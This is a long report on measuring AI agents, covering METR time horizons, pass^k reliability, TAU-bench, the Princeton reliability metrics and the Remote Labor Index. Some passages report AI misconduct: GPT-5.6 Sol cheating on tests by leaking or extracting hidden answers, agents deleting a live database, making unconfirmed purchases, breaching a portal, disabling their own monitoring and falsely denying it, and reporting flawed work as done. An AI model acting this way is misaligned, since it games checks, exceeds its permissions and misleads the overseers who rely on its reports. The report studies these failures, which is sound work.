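| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from the 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example to more than three and a half hours on the newer suite, although the model had not changed. Most of the differences come from the tasks and from chance. METR also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the switch alone moved GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. All of these changes are within the confidence intervals, which are wide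 enough that "about two hours" and "about three and a half hours" are compatible results.

The estimated growth rate also changed, though by less. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, whichever suite METR used for the recent ones. Switching to the new suite shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the latest models, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

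The two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, so they are not independent evidence. An independent test of the trend would need a new set of tasks.

METR also compared different trends fitted to the horizons themselves. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady doubling fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data would shift the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a sensible choice for describing past progress, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

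By early 2026, few test tasks were still too hard for the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Still, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

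The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs a good number of tasks that the model usually fails as well as ones it usually solves. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to Cotra. Whether the horizon came out at 8 hours or 30 therefore depended on a handful of results on the remaining tasks. The lengths of these tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

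In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Few of its tasks take longer than a day, so an agent with a true horizon of 20 hours would get similar results to one with a horizon of 60.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

METR (2026) ran the suite on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results, depending on how it scored reward hacking, which METR calls cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

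| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the low estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The high estimate of 270 hours would mean it can do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

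Each rule has a different flaw. If METR counts cheating as failure, an agent that could have done the task honestly gets the same result as one that could not, so the horizon may be too low. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine the upper end of the curve. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval effectively has no upper limit.

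The 11.3-hour figure suits someone who wants to delegate work, because an agent that steals the answer has not done the job. The choice is harder for someone who wants to know the most the model can do, for instance to judge whether it is dangerous. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

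METR also suspects that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer rules against cheating might have produced fewer disputed runs and a narrower range. A few disputed runs change the estimate far more at this level than they did for GPT-4, whose horizon fell among dozens of short tasks that METR could time properly.

### What statistical checks leave standing

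METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's public results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In place of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they let the data determine the shape:

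log-odds of success = a − b × f(log t)

Here a is the model's ability, b is a constant shared by all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, the result is METR's formula with the same k for every model.

The line was mostly close to straight, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

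This mostly changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024. They moved most for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also checked how well each curve predicted results on task families they had held back. Their curves did better on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of.

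They do not challenge the exponential growth, and one of their results helps to explain why METR's chart looks so regular. When they rescaled and plotted each model's ability (a in the formula above) without converting it into human time, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The steady growth on these tasks therefore seems real. Its units are less reliable, because in the flat stretch an extra ten minutes of horizon indicates very little about what a model can do.

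The flat stretch illustrates a broader complaint. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Without such units, Lewis argues, nobody can establish that one model was a big leap and the next a small step, or that AI as a whole is improving exponentially. This is persuasive about AI as a whole. But hours of human work are already equal units, so the argument doesn't apply to the narrower claim that the length of the METR tasks agents complete half the time has been doubling every few months.

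The human time for each task may be wrong, since it often rests on a few people or on an estimate, but METR treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November, carried that uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are when many people fail. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

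The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR caused such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and has asked METR for the data that would settle the question. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 32 hours for the longest ones, the true rise is five doublings in the same period. The true doubling time would then be 20% shorter than estimated, and METR would be understating the speed of progress.

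None of these corrections makes the tasks more like ordinary work. In its original study, METR rated tasks for "messiness", a set of features that are typical of hard real-world tasks but less common in its own. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline. The figure is long out of date, since it covers models from early 2025 or before, but the objection to the level of the horizons is still reasonable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records of its own work.

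Human time may not be the right scale outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though horizons differed widely between them. But on video-understanding tasks, human time was only weakly related to whether a model succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relation is weak, a model could have a long measured horizon and still fail many short tasks.

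### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its outdated task suite on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with much longer estimated human times, and more open-ended tasks. It reports that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months (interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

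A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. The ends of the interval correspond to about fivefold and fiftyfold growth, so estimates of horizons in late 2027 can still differ widely. The update also doesn't clearly show that growth has sped up or slowed down. Time Horizon 1.1 gave doubling times of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024, and both are inside the new interval.

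The old and new suites also give roughly similar horizons. A horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. This check is loose because the February horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

Longer tasks solve the problem of agents passing everything but make the human times harder to establish. Hiring four professionals for a task of several weeks is slow and expensive compared with a two-hour task, and some of them will fail. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that longer tasks need not follow the nearly straight line between difficulty and human time seen in the existing ones. There could be another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where a month-long task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a week-long one, and a horizon could then rise quickly without much improvement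 in the model. They recommend that METR publish a plot of difficulty against human time with each new set of horizons, which would show any such stretch.

METR also tested judgment, which agents need to do research on their own. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

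Both tasks lack the fast feedback that helps reinforcement learning on code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models get no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

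## How often agents succeed when the same task is repeated

Running each task several times shows how consistent an agent is on that task, which a 50% time horizon does not. Models can rank differently depending on whether they must succeed once or every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. xAI's Grok solved 22 tasks at least once, but none in all eight attempts. OpenAI's Sol solved only 14 at least once, but solved five of those every time. Grok would look better in a demonstration, but a bank that needs the same job done correctly every day could give Sol five of the tasks and Grok none.

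### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k attempts) both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for daily work such as changing airline customers' flights. Each customer gets one attempt, and the airline needs all of those attempts to go well. A demonstration is closer to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because a company can try a task ten times and show the attempt that worked.

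Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as follows, then average over all the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of those sets contain only successes. Pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because there are only two failures and any four attempts must include a success.

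The calculation has to come before the averaging. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon show why, with about a third always solved, a third never solved and a third sometimes solved. METR does not give the success rate for "sometimes", but if it was one half, the figures compare with a coin flip on every task like this:

| | GPT-5, with tasks in thirds | A coin flip on every task |
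|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 50% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 1/3 + 1/3 × 15/16 ≈ 65% | 15/16 ≈ 94% |
| Pass^4 | 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/16 ≈ 35% | 1/16 ≈ 6% |

GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of attempts on average, and it succeeds four times in a row on about 35% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would be 6%. Retrying also helps less than it would in that case, since GPT-5 solves at most two thirds of the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

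More recent models show the same mixture. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models eight attempts at each of 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks. Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 69% of attempts. It completed 87% of the workpapers at least once and 44% all eight times, so it got 20 right every time, 19 some of the time and 6 never. Claude Fable 5.1 was three percentage points behind on a single attempt but 13 points behind on all eight.

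*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran 323 tasks three times each in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner. An attempt counts as a success only if it leaves the database exactly right, which requires an average of 25 changes. The last column gives results when the models could also write code that calls the same tools.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | All three | All three, with code |
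|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 64.7% | 22.0% | 40.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Grok 4.5 on a single attempt but slightly fewer in all three attempts. When using code, Claude completed a higher share of tasks in all three attempts than any other model. This is probably because a short program treats every song or meeting in a list the same way, while a model making dozens of separate calls may skip one. Across all the models, code cut the average number of tool calls per task from about 60 to 16. Developers can therefore make an agent more consistent by changing its tools.

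### TAU-bench

TAU-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow a return or an exchange on an order, but not both. The customer will choose whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

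The conversation can take any course as long as the end state is right. This makes grading quick but lets an agent pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

Yao and colleagues set the agent's model to its least random setting and let the simulated customer's wording vary, so their pass^k largely measures whether an agent can handle the same request phrased differently. The best agent in 2024, based on GPT-4o, solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so there were some tasks it solved nearly every time.

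Yao and colleagues examined 36 of the agent's failures. A little over half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. In about a quarter, the agent took the wrong kind of action. In one of those, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the policy warned that the exchange tool works only once per order. The agent exchanged the first item by itself and then could not exchange the second.

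Scores on these tasks have risen a lot. Sierra, which created the benchmark, reports in *τ-voice* that the best text-based agents score about 85% on a single attempt. Part of the rise may come from fixes to faulty tasks, which Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes.

The newest text-based part of the benchmark is harder. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* introduces a fictional bank with 698 internal documents, and a typical task needs information from about 19 of them. In March 2026, the best model solved 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6% on the same measures.

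Dividing pass^4 by the single-attempt rate gives the chance that an agent that succeeds at a task once will also succeed on its next three attempts. That chance rose from 36% to 55%, so consistency improved along with accuracy. The later tests let every model choose from several search methods, which may explain part of the gain.

### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model, which he fitted to METR's early data, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

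P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. A long task works like a series of short ones that must all succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task (0.9⁸), the same as for eight one-hour tasks in a row.

Ord's model has only one adjustable number, so it predicts that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. GPT-5's first measured 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes. For a ten-hour task, Ord's model gives a 5% chance of success, while METR's fitted curve gives 23%. GPT-5 therefore seems to do worse than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones.

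Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would produce this flattening even if the risk of failure per minute were constant within each task. For example, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half would succeed at 59% of the one-hour tasks (the average of 25% and 93%) and 25% of the ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. A single half-life chosen to match the 59% would predict about 0.5% at ten hours.

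Repeated runs of the same task test the model more directly, and the results count against reading it literally. If the agent had the same chance of failing in each minute, it would succeed about half the time on every task near the half-life. METR found instead that on about two thirds of such tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. Nguyen and Fithian also found that an agent's runs at the same task usually all have the same outcome. Much of the apparent risk per minute therefore comes from differences in which tasks the agent can do at all.

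The constant-risk model can still hold when agents fix their own mistakes. If an agent fixes 80% of its mistakes soon after making them, the failure rate falls to a fifth and the half-life becomes five times as long, but the risk per minute is still constant. That assumption fails when the agent can review all its work at the end. Huang and colleagues gave models completed workpapers, some with errors, and told them to correct any mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share of workpapers that met every criterion from 29% to 62%. Reviews also made some workpapers worse.

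Ord's half-life model fits best where a single mistake is final, as with the exchange tool that works only once. It fits less well where the agent can revise its work before handing it over, as with a document. The model is a reasonable rough guide to how the average success rate falls as tasks get longer, but a poor basis for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular task.

### The Princeton reliability study

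Pass^k measures only one kind of unreliability. An agent may also fail when a customer makes a typo, report success after failing, or do serious damage when it goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics.

They tested these models, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings:

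- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku

The study's models date from March 2024 to May 2026, so they do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 TAU-bench airline tasks five times. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because they had errors, such as wrong answer keys.

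**Consistency** is how similar an agent's repeated runs are. The main metric uses p, the share of runs at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves, and 0 for one that it solves half the time. Under the earlier table's assumption about GPT-5, its outcome consistency would be about 0.67. The metric deliberately ignores accuracy, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. Other metrics compare runs by the actions the agent took, their order, and the time and money spent.

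**Robustness** is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. Rabanser and colleagues altered the conditions in three ways:

1. They injected technical faults into 20% of the agent's calls to tools and other services. The most common were timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests.
2. They changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
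3. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user. One version of a GAIA-style question reads "population of capital of country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

**Predictability** is whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. One metric checks whether, for instance, about 80% of the attempts rated 80 succeeded. A second checks whether successful attempts had higher ratings than failed ones. The overall measure is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence c, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

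predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. GPT-4o read the logs and judged both:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% still has a safety score of 0.99.

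Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on TAU-bench and barely on GAIA, whose open-ended questions allow many more ways to go wrong. Agents tended to take similar actions from one run to the next, but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

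Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well, but rewritten requests caused larger drops in performance, especially on GAIA. The fault result may overstate the models' robustness, because in the published pseudocode the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, each with a higher chance of success. If the experiments worked that way, an error reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

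*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming, data and tool-use benchmarks and found that those that handled rewording well often failed when the task's structure changed. In some versions, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker, or choose among tools that included decoys. These results do not really conflict with the previous study, since renaming a field is a much smaller change than moving the instructions to another system.

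Newer models, particularly Claude, gave confidence ratings that matched their overall success rate more closely, but they did not get consistently better at recognising which attempts had failed. A user might therefore learn that an agent is right 70% of the time, for example, and still not be able to tell which of its work to check.

### How much the overall score can show

A reviewer of the preprint on the website PREreview questioned the equal weighting of such different qualities. In a bank, for example, resource use matters less than harmful errors. The reviewer also suggested that related metrics might count the same property twice, and criticised the reliance on self-reported confidence and on an AI judge whose reliability is unknown.

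Another problem with the predictability score is that it partly measures accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate, and many agents come close to this. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks, agents with success rates of 65%, 50% and 45% have predictability scores of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.48.

The same page, a snapshot from March 2026, allows a comparison between the most accurate agent and the least accurate:

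| | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.1% | 32.1% |
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Overall reliability | 0.88 | 0.69 |

More than four fifths of the gap in overall reliability comes from predictability. Robustness scores are already so high that they can improve little, which also limits how fast the average can rise. A slow rise in the overall score is therefore weaker evidence than the separate results for consistency and for recognising failures.

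*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by using many of the Princeton metrics without combining them. It proposes that testers set a minimum for each metric before they run the agent. That way, an agent could not make up for prohibited actions by being cheap and consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also discuss a more basic objection, that reliability will improve on its own as models do, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They answer that this holds only at or near perfect accuracy, and that until then two equally accurate agents can be very different to work with.

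In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight-line projection of their results would reach 100% reliability in three years, but they do not believe it because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they think agents need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before reliability stops being a concern. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44% on eight audit attempts in a row, far below that range, though audit work is harder than many jobs that companies might automate.

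### Failures in use

Rabanser and colleagues describe three failures that affected real users: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They argue that tests on their metrics could have revealed each weakness before release. That is plausible for the chatbot, which anyone could have tested by asking it the same question in several ways. It is less certain for the database deletion, because they did not test Replit's product and a test of ordinary size can easily miss a rare failure.

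Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every thousand tasks. Each model made 130 attempts at the airline tasks under normal conditions, and this agent would have an 88% chance of completing that many without an incident. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, an agent that handles a few thousand requests a day would probably cause its first incident within hours.

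Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more cases in October 2026, several of them from the companies' own testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but nobody detected and reported what had happened for two months.

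Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by the middle of that month. In one of the most serious, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

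These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often, because neither count comes with the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, and the companies can report only what they noticed. A rise in disclosures could mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using them more, or that monitoring has improved.

Many of the cases involve an agent that carries on when it should stop, and milder forms of this appear in benchmarks. Sierra found that many models complete a customer's request correctly and then do something the customer did not ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. In the audit tests, agents often filled in a section using whatever documents they had, when they should have recorded that the necessary evidence was missing.

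That habit also produces false reports of completion. An auditor who reads the finished workpaper sees a completed procedure and has no reason to look for the gap. The browser agents that Artificial Analysis tested also reported most of their flawed work as done without mentioning any limitation. Asking the agent how confident it is would not reliably expose the problem. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence ratings from most models were no better than chance at separating good attempts from bad ones.

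An undetected error can cost far more than a visible one, so the average success rate is a poor guide to an agent's value. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests and saves a company five dollars on each one it gets right. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time but its ten failures go unnoticed and cost $10,000 each, the company loses about $50,000 overall. If another agent fails on 10% of the same requests, but staff notice each failure at once and fix it for two dollars, the company gains $43,000.

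Human review can make an agent's failures much less harmful. A programmer who reads a bad patch before merging it loses a few minutes, while an agent with direct access to the live system may do the damage before anyone looks. Companies can also limit the worst outcome without improving the model, for example by denying an agent permission to delete data or requiring a person to approve payments. Anthropic took a similar step after its October findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

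## How agents do on paid projects and everyday professional work

Several organisations now judge agents' work as a client or manager would, by whether the finished product, such as a floor plan or a chart for a report, is good enough to use. On freelance projects, the best agent's work was as good as a professional's 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Inside OpenAI, agents now finish almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents have improved quickly on both kinds of work, but OpenAI's records imply a much shorter time horizon than benchmark trends do.

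### How the Remote Labor Index works

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 jobs that professionals, most of them freelancers on the website Upwork, had already done. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI. The two organisations paid 358 freelancers for samples of past work and kept projects that came with the client's brief, the finished product and all the input files needed to repeat the job. The work covers 23 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

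Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues also tried a checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

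In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, matched the professional on six of the 240 projects. These six projects were cheaper than average, making up 2.5% of the projects but 1.2% of their total value. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Another drew a house that looked different from each angle. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and interactive charts.

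The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work deserved rejection, and two judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. Judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to notice a missing file but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a building plan.

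The index also can't measure how often a second professional would match the first, because each project has only one professional's work for comparison. The freelancers chose which samples to sell and presumably picked jobs that had gone well. Maintainers who reviewed code for METR accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so people might score well below 100% on the index too.

The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes agents look more capable than they are. It also leaves out back-end programming, which agents tend to be good at, because judges could not easily evaluate it on the index's website.

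### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows how the automation rate has risen. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Published | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
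| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 |

The definition of success is the same throughout, but the agents' working conditions differ. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They ran in Claude Code or Codex, scaffolds that many developers use, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out.

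No model in the July chart was tested under both the old and the new conditions, so the chart doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds and larger budgets. The comparison among the July models is also slightly uneven. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because its tokens cost more and the Center for AI Safety wanted most projects to finish within the limit.

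Fable 5's result also changed after its first publication. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported a rate of 16.1% that covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% falls between the two.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports the 41.3% for the model at high reasoning effort. That result is comparable to the July figures only if Anthropic used the same budget, reviewing agent and human judges. Comparing models within Anthropic's own table is safer, and Fable 5.2's rate there is about twice that of either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is also very unlikely to be due to chance, because with 240 projects the margin of error is about five percentage points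 on the lower figure and six on the higher one.

Scores depend heavily on whether people or an automated judge grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on four older models. It scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%, but still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

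One of GPT-5.5's products suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software.

A higher automation rate also lowers the cost of each acceptable product. If a client paid the full $150 cap for every attempt, each acceptable product would cost about $950 at an automation rate of 15.8% and about $360 at 41.3%, compared with an average of $633 for a professional's. The agent figures are upper limits, since many attempts cost less than the cap, but they leave out the time someone spends finding the acceptable products. Even at the higher rate, that person would have to reject about 59 of every 100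 attempts.

### Epoch AI's own work

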